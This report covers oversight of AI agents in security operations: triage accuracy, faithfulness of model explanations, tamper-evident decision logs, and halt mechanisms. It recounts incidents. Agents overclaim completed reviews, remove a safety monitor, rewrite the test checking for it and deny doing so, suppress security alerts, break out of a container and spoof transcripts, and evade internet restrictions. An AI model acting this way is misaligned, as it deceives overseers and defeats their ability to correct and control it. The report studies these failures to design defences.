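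The base rate of attacks also matters. The framework's false positive rate was 0.06 to 0.08 in scenarios with odd logins and phishing. If that is the share of harmless events it flags, and one event in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct even if it caught every attack.

Tsegai and colleagues tested agents built on real language models. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM and gave each agent one alert at a time, 1,247 in all. The agent had to search for evidence and then either dismiss the alert or escalate it. The researchers tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, and each missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts.

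The agents often dismissed an alert because a search had returned nothing. When their searches for surrounding activity came back empty, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, so it is weak grounds for a dismissal, which needs a justification just as a containment does. Asking the model to review its own decisions made them worse overall. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but turned 132 wrong.

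Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, a system in which one agent commits to a proposed decision, a second agent with a separate context challenges it, and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones.

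These figures come from only one attack scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules triggered by web server scanning. The figures also imply about 12 false escalations among 1,022 harmless alerts. At those rates, if one alert in 1,000 were an attack, about 8% of escalations would be correct. That may be accurate enough for calling an analyst, but not for taking a server offline.

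### Whether a model's stated reasons can serve

Agents built on language models produce reasons in words, both in a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its answer) and in explanations afterwards. Researchers have tested whether a forum can rely on these reasons by changing something that influences the model and checking whether the stated reasons include it. In several such tests, including one from 2025 that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites, models frequently followed a hint in the prompt that their reasoning left out.

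In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists on which one item almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out and gave a reason, either absurd (avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans) or plausible (avoid Einstein because pseudoscientists have misused the name). Over 45,000 responses, the share that included the expected item fell from above 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason.

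When asked why they had left the item out, the models gave the real cause in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases where the inserted reason was absurd, and in 14.2% to 70.9% where it was plausible. Otherwise they typically gave a more respectable reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The set-up is artificial, because a model's reasoning doesn't normally contain sentences inserted by someone else. But a SOC agent does read text written by attackers, and if some of that text influences a decision, these results give little reason to expect the agent to report it.

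*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a different test. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to self-knowledge.

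But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved. The principle is a respectable justification for the first choice, but it can't have been the reason for it.

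Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. Neither did better than another model trained on the same data, so they found no sign of self-knowledge. This result doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues, who used larger models and didn't train them for the task. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none improved another model's predictions of its behaviour. A SOC therefore can't yet replace the agent's stated reasons with a reliable reading of its internal state.

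*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that otherwise a model may keep writing long after it has settled on one. An agent's reasoning about a complex intrusion may therefore be more trustworthy than its reasoning for a snap judgement. But newer models may not be easier to read. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning.

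### Reports about what the agent did

An agent's reasons are hard to check because nobody can observe them directly. Its report of its actions is easier to check, since there is usually a log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

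Nobody had told these agents to hide anything, and no opponent was involved. Agents can also misreport security problems. In an experiment in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents unknowingly ran planted code in 62 trials. Thirteen of their final reports mentioned the security issue. Three of those denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those three trials.

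Making the agent fill in a form may not fix this. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a case study in which the model completed such a form in the same pass as its answer, and the form repeated the prose. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans and reports with their logged actions, and found that when an agent has departed from its plan, its report drifts towards the plan. This is a problem for a SOC because investigators most need to know about those departures.

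In a case OpenAI published in October 2026, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor on October 6 and then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the sequence of events. A user had asked the agent to copy a piece of software from a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor, which watches for AI misbehaviour. When the agent passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this requirement to "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then treated the phrase as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The agent reported the work finished without mentioning any of this. When the user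 asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

Three days earlier, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent had suppressed alerts to OpenAI's security team because a researcher had told it not to post messages while it searched the company's chat. It reported only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left the researcher unaware of the suppressed alerts.

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet for why its agents disabled their own monitoring. The cause may be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports, or some tendency in the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI plans to compare paired test cases, rerun the agents from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity.

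Two incidents can't establish how often agents do this, but they show that asking the agent isn't a reliable check, even when the question is simple and direct. The user could have found the right answer by reading the changed code, but not by running the altered test, because the agent had rewritten the test as well as the code it was meant to check.

### Evidence that others can check

One response is to justify an action only with evidence that someone can check without trusting the model. If an agent reports that a program renamed 4,000 files between 02:01 and 02:03, an analyst can check this in the file system's log. The report directs the analyst to the evidence, so the justification doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

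Dykstra (2026) develops this into a general proposal in *Accountable partial understanding*. Nobody fully understands a large software system, so Dykstra thinks the realistic choice is between accountable and unaccountable partial understanding. Dykstra sets six conditions for accountable partial understanding. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an agent that has isolated a file server.

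| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | State what a claim covers and what must hold for it to be true | "This is ransomware" assumes that no migration is under way |
| Inspectable evidence | Let people check the claim independently of the agent that made it | A file log that the agent can't edit |
| Assigned responsibility | Make a person or role answerable for accepting the evidence and the remaining doubt | The shift supervisor |
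| Visible residual unknowns | Record what nobody has verified | Nobody has reached the server's owner |
| Actionability | Give each recipient information they can use | The analyst sees how to reconnect the server |
| Temporal maintenance | Notice when a change makes the evidence out of date | A new calendar entry reopens the case |

Of the design principles that Dykstra derives from these conditions, decoupled evidence bears most on justification. An agent that makes a change, writes the tests, summarises the results and declares them sufficient has only vouched for itself. Dykstra describes three ways to avoid this. An organisation can check the agent's work with tools that the agent neither wrote nor modified. It can keep the agent away from the approval policy, the logging settings and the tests. It can also have an independently governed tool or person try to refute the agent's claim.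 The second measure would have prevented the rewritten test at OpenAI. For the third, using two models with the same prompts, tools and data adds redundancy without real independence, as with two detectors reading one log.

Dykstra also proposes two ways to test whether these arrangements work. The first, evidence linkage, is whether an auditor can trace each claim behind an action to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. The second, invalidation latency, is the time a system takes to detect that its earlier understanding no longer holds. An auditor could measure it by cutting off a data source or changing a configuration and watching whether the system flags the affected claims and narrows the agent's authority. Neither measure has a track record. Dykstra presents the proposal as a framework and leaves open how to measure accountable understanding in practice.

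It is harder to say whether an action is justified if the evidence was good but the agent acted for some other reason. Suppose the logs clearly showed ransomware, but the agent isolated the server because its name resembled that of a server in an earlier incident. A reviewer judging only this action can accept it, since the evidence was available and sufficient. But the agent's reason should alarm anyone deciding whether to let it act alone tomorrow, because the next server with a similar name may be healthy. Explanations matter for this second decision, so even the partial success that Mayne and colleagues found is useful. A SOC can also test the agent directly, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma, by replaying the case with the server's name changed.

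Checking evidence without the model's help doesn't protect against an attacker who planted it. In the case of the deleted calendar entry, every item would have passed inspection, and an independent reviewer would also have approved the isolation. Dykstra lists manipulated logs and poisoned context among the attacks that such arrangements still have to withstand. To defend against these attacks, a SOC needs to know who could have written each piece of evidence as well as what it contains.

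## Decision records that survive an attack

A decision record is the stored evidence from which someone can later reconstruct and judge one automated decision. A forum can check that evidence only if it still exists, unaltered, when the forum examines it. That may be months after the event, and by then both an intruder and the team whose agent made the mistake may have had access to the logs.

### What the record has to contain

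An outsider should be able to establish from the record what the system saw, which versions of the model, prompt, policy and playbook it used, what options it considered, what it did, who could have stopped it, and what happened next. Kang and colleagues recommend recording most of this, along with confidence scores. They also want each model, prompt, plugin and playbook to carry an identifier from an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the parts of an AI system. Without version identifiers, an investigator may examine the current policy instead of the one the agent acted under.

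The table shows what a record of the migration case might contain. The names, times and numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | D-2041, 02:03:40, clock within 0.2 seconds of the reference | Evidence store |
| What the system saw | 4,000 files renamed on server APP-7 between 02:01 and 02:03, with a copy of the file log | File system sensor |
| What it lacked | Change calendar last updated 31 hours earlier | Policy checker |
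| Versions | Model 5.1, prompt 12, containment policy 8, ransomware playbook 3, scope declaration 6 | Agent platform |
| Authority | Reversible automated state; scope check returned "allowed" | Policy checker |
| Options considered | Ask the supervisor, slow the connections, or isolate; chose to isolate, with 0.93 confidence in ransomware | Agent |
| What it did | Isolated the server at 02:03:41, ended 212 sessions at 02:03:42, froze the service account at 02:03:44 | Network switch, application server, identity system |
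| Who could have stopped it | Shift supervisor, alerted at 02:03:41, opened the alert at 02:09 | Alerting system |
| What followed | Owner confirmed an approved migration at 02:17; server back at 02:21 | Supervisor, as a later entry |
| Link | Hash of the previous entry | Evidence store |

The agent writes only the row on options. The other rows come from people or components that the agent doesn't control, so a forum can compare the agent's account with theirs. The supervisor adds the outcome as a new entry without changing the earlier ones, because a forum needs to see what anyone knew at 02:03, without hindsight.

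In this case the row on missing information matters most, because an ordinary log does not record a calendar update that never arrived. With that row, the forum can see that the SOC let the agent keep its authority while the calendar was more than a day out of date.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, divides such evidence into four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts, approvals, refusals and messages between agents. Action records hold what happened at the point where an action took effect. Delegation records hold the authority one party passed to another, and authorization transition records hold each change in what an agent may do. Reading the transition records in order shows what authority was in force at any moment.

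All four types of record share an identifier, so an investigator can follow a supervisor's instruction through several agents to the command one of them ran. This would have helped in the OpenAI case, where an agent weakened a safety requirement to "as appropriate" while handing the job to a subagent. An interaction record would have preserved the wording of that handover.

### Activity logs, decision records and replays

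An activity log lists events such as logins, commands and connections in order. A log of the migration case would show the renaming and then the isolation, and the investigator would have to guess how the two were related. The decision record supplies that link. A replay differs from both in that someone gives the saved inputs to the system again and watches what it does.

A decision record is needed even when the inputs can be replayed, because the same inputs may not produce the same decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, because the model involves chance and its context and environment vary. A language model usually draws each next word at random from a weighted list, and one different word early on can lead to a different investigation. The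 agent also fetches data as it works, so if someone reran it the next morning with live tools, it would find an updated calendar and leave the server alone. The vendor may also have changed or withdrawn the model.

Replaying a decision on saved inputs is still informative if someone does it many times. If 31 of 50 replays isolate the server, the agent's decision was not much more consistent than a coin toss, which is a good reason to reduce its authority. If none of the 50 does, either the agent rarely makes that choice or the saved inputs lack something that influenced it. Neither result establishes what the agent did that night, so the investigator also needs the record. For the replay to work, that record must include the full results of the agent's searches, since a summary leaves out material the model read.

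### Chaining the entries together

A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes to its entries but doesn't prevent them. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, specifies SHA-256, a common hash function with a 32-byte output. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

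In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i).

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value. The table shows a chain of four entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters. The last column shows the chain after someone at the SOC changed entry 2 to hide the stale calendar and recomputed the hashes.

| i | Entry | Original h(i) | h(i) after the change |
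|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:01 Files renamed on APP-7 | 7a41 | 7a41 |
| 2 | 02:03 Calendar 31 hours old (changed to "up to date") | c09e | 4f72 |
| 3 | 02:03 Server isolated | 15d8 | 9b0c |
| 4 | 02:21 Server reconnected | e6b3 | 2d5a |

If the culprit changes only the text of entry 2, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 4f72, finds c09e in the log, and knows that something is wrong. The culprit can replace c09e with 4f72, but then entry 3 no longer checks out, because its stored hash was computed using c09e. Repairing entry 3 breaks entry 4. Someone who controls the whole log can repair every later entry in a fraction of a second with a computer, which makes the chain consistent again.

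The change shows only in the last hash. An auditor who already holds e6b3 will see that the new value, 2d5a, doesn't match, and no further editing will make it match. So the SOC must regularly send its latest hash somewhere that neither an intruder nor its own staff can reach, such as an outside auditor or a public log. It should also send the number of entries, since deleting the last few leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

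Sharif also allows signatures, which stop an outsider from rebuilding the chain without the signing key. They protect less against the log's owner, who has the key, or an intruder who has stolen it. Another draft submitted to the IETF, on evidence of what agents have done, starts from the same problem: the operator can change any audit log it controls, so others must be able to verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation.

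Sending the hash to an outside system protects only the entries logged before it was sent. If the SOC sends it every minute, an intruder who takes over the log can still rewrite up to a minute of earlier entries and write anything they like from then on.

### Proofs for a log with a million entries

Checking a chain is slow because an auditor who wants to confirm that one old entry belongs to it has to work through every later entry. The SOC may also not want to show the auditor all of those entries. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, called the root.

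For the four entries above, call the hashes of the individual entries a₁ to a₄. The log computes

b₁ = H(a₁, a₂), b₂ = H(a₃, a₄), root = H(b₁, b₂).

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the SOC gives the auditor the entry and the hashes a₁ and b₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get b₁, combines that with b₂, and compares the result with the root received earlier. The auditor never sees the other three entries.

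Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The auditor can also check that the log has only grown. When the four-entry log reaches eight entries, its old root becomes the root of the new tree's left half. The SOC sends one hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the old root, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

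Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of this design. It keeps public logs of the certificates that verify websites' identities, so that a site's owner can spot a certificate that nobody at the company requested. Major browsers reject a public certificate unless it comes with evidence that it has been submitted to such logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a similar service for agents' records, which gives the SOC a receipt for each registered record.

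The operator of such a log could still show one root to one auditor and another to everyone else. Auditors can catch this by comparing the roots they received. For deployments that must withstand a compromised log, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering each record with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

A valid proof shows that an entry existed when the log issued the root, but not that the entry is true or that the log records everything that happened.

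### Who writes to the log

If an agent can edit its own log, an innocent-looking instruction may lead it to destroy evidence. In a scenario from the six agencies' guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

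Kang and colleagues go further and require a vault that the agent cannot rewrite. For high-impact systems they recommend a one-way channel such as a data diode, hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. An intruder on the SOC's network can then send new messages to the vault but can't change old ones. Because nothing comes back, the sender can't detect that a message went missing, but numbering the messages lets the vault detect gaps.

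Protecting the store of decision records doesn't help if the agent can control what goes into it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) because they wrongly believed that a grader would read them. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, during which they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

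The agents eventually broke out of their container, the closed environment they were meant to work in, and replaced part of the system that ran their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, an agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found such falsified commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were obvious small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain over these transcripts would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when recorded.

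Some agents also considered deleting the logs inside their containers, but correctly concluded that the copies that mattered were stored elsewhere. Separate storage worked as intended here, but the transcript was vulnerable because it depended on a component the agents had replaced.

The remedy is to record each action where it takes effect. Under Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the service that receives a request records what it received, whatever the agent reports. In the migration case, the network switch would record the isolation, and that entry would remain even if the agent falsified its own transcript. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that this fails if the service does not keep honest records, or if all the operators collude.

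### Clocks

A hash chain fixes the order of entries within one log but not across several. If the calendar server records an update at 02:03:39 and the network switch records the isolation at 02:03:41, the agent appears to have ignored the update. But if the two clocks disagree by five seconds, the agent may not have had the update when it acted. Each source therefore needs to synchronise its clock with a common reference and record how far off it is, and the evidence store should add its own timestamp when an entry arrives.

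The problem is worst when a clock error also causes the incident. In Kang and colleagues' mass-lockout scenario, a clock error makes valid login codes fail, so records that rely on the same clock would carry wrong times too. A root held by an outside auditor provides some protection. If the auditor received it at 02:05, every entry it covers existed by then, whatever the SOC's own clocks showed.

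### Retention, privacy and secrecy

A decision record should contain a copy of the evidence behind the decision, not just a pointer to a log, because investigators often learn of an intrusion long after it began, when the SIEM may already have deleted the log. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) compares eleven legal, industry and technical frameworks and recommends keeping agents' records for at least 12 months, though the legal minimum varies.

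Keeping everything also creates risks. Prompts and search results contain employees' messages, customers' details and sometimes passwords. An intruder who read the records could also learn what the SOC can detect and what it tends to miss. And a log that nobody can delete from conflicts with people's requests to have their data erased.

A common compromise is to put only a hash in the permanent log and keep the content elsewhere, where the SOC can restrict access and eventually delete it. But if the content is one of 500 employees' names, anyone can hash all 500 and find the match, so the SOC should add a long random value before hashing and store it with the content. Once the SOC deletes both, the hash reveals nothing about the name.

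Kühlewind and Birkholz, who also favour this arrangement, point out that registering a record still reveals that something happened at that time. An intruder watching a public log could take a burst of entries at 3 a.m. as a sign that the SOC had noticed the attack. The SOC can avoid this by publishing only a root at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened.

Privacy and accountability still conflict. After the SOC deletes the content, a forum can confirm that the SOC recorded a decision at 02:03 but can no longer judge whether the decision was reasonable. So the SOC should consider the forum's needs when choosing the deletion date, and keep the evidence for a contested decision until the dispute is over.

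### Evidence completeness

Kang and colleagues measure the quality of the evidence by its completeness, the fraction of the required items that are available at the time of the incident:

EC = required items available / required items.

By default, the evidence passes if EC is at least 0.95. In their analysis, the migration case passes on evidence even though the agent was outside its scope. This is the right result, because an organisation can document a bad decision well.

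EC weights every item equally. If the SOC requires 20 items and 19 are available, EC is 0.95 and the evidence passes, even if the missing item is the state of the change calendar, without which nobody can judge the case. An intruder who can delete one item would choose one like that. It would be safer to always require a few named fields and apply the 0.95 threshold to the rest. EC also counts a false item as available, so the falsified OpenAI transcripts would not have lowered the score.

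### Logging standards in 2026

Several common standards for these records are in development, but few are finished for SOCs to follow. The most advanced is ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. A draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage.

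The European committees CEN and CENELEC are developing a standard, *prEN 18229-1*, to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027. According to Smith, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, and the European one connects it to the Act. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for June 2027.

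The IETF work so far consists of drafts by individuals, which anyone may submit. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, last revised in September 2026, describes the roles and types of record. Birkholz and colleagues specify a file format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, with a signature over the whole. Sharif's draft, revised in August, covers similar material. In May, Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated a proposed charter for a working group on auditing agents (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*), and supporters requested an IETF meeting to discuss forming the group. The architecture still had no formal standing at the IETF in September.

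Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework, to trace requests through their software, which helps engineers find faults. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that existing tracing methods would need extending to carry identity, delegation and authority, and they list the relationship to OpenTelemetry as an open question. A SOC can therefore build on its existing traces, but it shouldn't assume that they amount to decision records.

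### Whether anyone can read it all

One objection to this record-keeping is that nobody will be able to read the records. The six agencies accept much of this objection. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context, and the resulting logs are often repetitive, loosely structured and hard to get useful information from.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test of the objection. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1.2 million entries, amounting to more than 70,000 messages and files, from an unauthorised message board that some 1,200 agents had used. They also had the 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, so 1,300 transcripts of that length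 would occupy one full-time reader for more than 30 years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents sorted messages into categories and picked out passages for people to read, using about $400,000 of computing credits and producing well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand and tested coverage by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because containers had been reset, so the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

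This was enough to establish a good deal, including when the board began, which agent coordinated much of the work, and how about 700 agents came to join the attack. It left other things uncertain:

- **The AI readers' accuracy.** One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description.
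- **The AI readers' honesty.** About 5% of the attacking agents were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have done. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of the report objected that the method would fail catastrophically if the models really were cooperating with one another.
- **The integrity of the board.** OpenAI copied the board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights that probably made it feasible to edit or delete messages. METR thought material changes unlikely but couldn't exclude them.
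- **The timing.** The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **The main model's behaviour.** OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so METR couldn't run it again.

OpenAI has also published its own reconstruction, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings. METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't set out to confirm it.

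Several of these gaps come from how OpenAI kept the records, so a SOC can avoid them by timestamping each action as it happens, sending hashes outside the organisation, and storing transcripts where a reset can't erase them. There is also less to read when a forum has a specific question. Someone who wants to know why an agent isolated APP-7 can start from decision D-2041 and follow its links to a few pages of evidence. METR had to search for its starting points because nobody had kept decision records for the agents.

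A SOC will still need AI readers for wider questions, such as whether the agent has been isolating servers on weak evidence all year. It can use a different model from the one under investigation and have people check a random sample of the AI reader's findings. If they check 100 findings and all are correct, the error rate among those it reports is probably below 3%. People also need to sample the cases the AI reader passed over, because that estimate doesn't cover them.

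## Ways to stop or undo an automated action

A decision record helps a forum judge the migration case afterwards, but it doesn't restore customers' service. To restore it, a person has to override the agent, which means blocking, interrupting or reversing its action, or halting the agent.

### Four kinds of override

A veto blocks an action before the system starts it. An interruption stops an action partway through. A reversal undoes a finished action. A halt stops the whole system, which prevents new actions but does not undo earlier ones. Which of these can work depends largely on how long the action takes.

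| Override | Milliseconds: ending a login session | Minutes: isolating 400 laptops one by one | Days: resetting every employee's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Only if the system waits for an answer, which takes far longer than the action | Possible, but the attack may spread during the wait | Possible, and an hour's wait costs little |
| Interruption | Impossible | Possible if someone notices early | Possible, with time to ask colleagues |
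| Reversal | The user can log in again, but unsaved work is gone | Possible, one laptop at a time | Unwise, because the old passwords include the stolen ones |
| Halt | Prevents only the next action | Saves the remaining laptops | Leaves the remaining departments with their old passwords |

Many containment actions belong in the first column. In the migration case, the agent completed all three of its containment actions within seconds, long before the supervisor opened the alert, so the supervisor could only reverse them. Reversal was still useful because an isolation takes a second to carry out but lasts until someone lifts it.

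When an action is slower, stopping it a few minutes sooner makes a large difference. If the agent isolates one laptop every three seconds, it needs 20 minutes to isolate all 400. A supervisor who stops it after five minutes will find 100 laptops offline, but the other 300 will still be connected.

A supervisor can intervene in a running agent without stopping it completely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists six ways to intervene: pause the agent, modify the action, narrow the agent's authority, escalate to a person, defer the action, or roll back. A supervisor who doubts some of the isolations could limit the agent's authority to laptops where a second sensor has fired. In this architecture, a deferred action can become a rollback when its time runs out. A SOC that uses such timeouts has to decide beforehand what should happen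 when nobody answers.

### The chance that someone steps in

Kang and colleagues define intervention probability as

P_int(s, t) = Pr(qualified override within τ | s, t),

where s is the agent's control state, t is the time, and τ is the period within which an override still helps. They estimate it from three sources: logs of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, the availability of the channels for giving an override, and confirmation that qualified people are on call. The person must be able to understand the action as well as stop it.

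They don't say how to combine the three sources. A simple method is to multiply. Suppose someone answers the alert in time in 95% of cases, the override channel works 99% of the time, and the person who answers understands the situation 90% of the time. Then

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85,

so about one time in seven, nobody makes a competent override before it is too late.

The third factor is the hardest to measure, because acknowledgement logs record only that someone clicked. A SOC can estimate it with drills in which the organisers know the right answer. But if staff get 45 of 50 drills right, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.78 to 0.97, which puts the product between 0.73 and 0.91.

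The supervisor in the migration case took a little over five minutes to open the alert, which counts as a success if the SOC sets τ at ten minutes but a failure if it sets τ at five. The SOC should base τ on how fast the outage does damage, but if it is under pressure to pass its audit, it will be tempted to base τ on how quickly its staff can respond.

On an ordinary night, multiplying the probabilities is fairly safe because, given those figures, the chance that all three conditions hold must be between 0.84 and 0.90, however they are related.

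An attacker, however, can lower the figures. Suppose the alerts, the staff chat and the halt button all depend on the company's single login system. An intruder who controls that system can silence the alerts and disable the button together. The intruder might also start a noisy attack elsewhere to distract the staff. If these attacks cut the three factors to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the product falls to 0.18. If they disable the channel completely, the product is zero.

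Past averages would hardly show the danger. If the figure is 0.85 over 999 ordinary alerts and zero during one attack, the average over all 1,000 is still 0.849. The SOC needs a separate estimate for nights when someone is working against it, and it can get one only by running drills under those conditions. A tester might flood the analysts with alerts and cut off the main channel before the agent makes its mistake.

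Kang and colleagues' audit has a similar weakness. Human oversight passes if at least 95% of overrides arrive within the time limit τ. The slowest 5% probably include overrides made at night and on holidays, when an intruder would choose to attack.

### Building a halt that works

In Kang and colleagues' design, a qualified operator must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels. These might be a button on the SOC's console and a phone call to an engineer who cancels the agent's logins from a separate network, but two buttons behind the same login system would count as only one channel.

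The halt must also reduce the agent's authority without giving intruders a new way in. If a halt automatically activates an emergency administrator account so that people can take over, an intruder who has stolen that account's password would have a reason to trigger a halt. Kang and colleagues ask for a record of each use of emergency access, a map of what depends on the agent, and a review after each halt.

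On September 20, 2026, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI after a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first reply arrived at 9:50, and the monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later. A reviewer saw the alert at 10:05, and staff ended the run by hand at 12:34. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

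A person responded within three minutes, but the override took another 149 minutes, so a log of acknowledgements alone would have made the response look good. Staff were supposed to back up the automatic safeguard, but when no automatic stop occurred, they may have assumed the run was meant to continue. A halt system should therefore alert staff to its own failures as prominently as to the original problem.

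In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the mechanism. Each research job gets an identifier, which it must send with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses all later requests from the job.

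OpenAI put the check in the inference engine to avoid relying on the code of individual jobs, which researchers change constantly. The halt therefore doesn't depend on the agent either. A SOC can do the same by putting its halt in the service that passes the agent's commands to the firewall and the login system.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent responses so that the engine doesn't have to query Control Room for every request. A job can keep using an old permission until the cache updates, an instance of the gap between check and execution. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

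The 35-second figure is measured from when Control Room receives the order, so it excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. If the reviewer had ordered such a halt at 10:05 in September, the model would have stopped by 10:06, about 16 minutes after the first outside reply. Detection and review would have taken almost all of that time. In the migration case, a halt that took 35 seconds would have come too late to prevent any of the agent's three actions.

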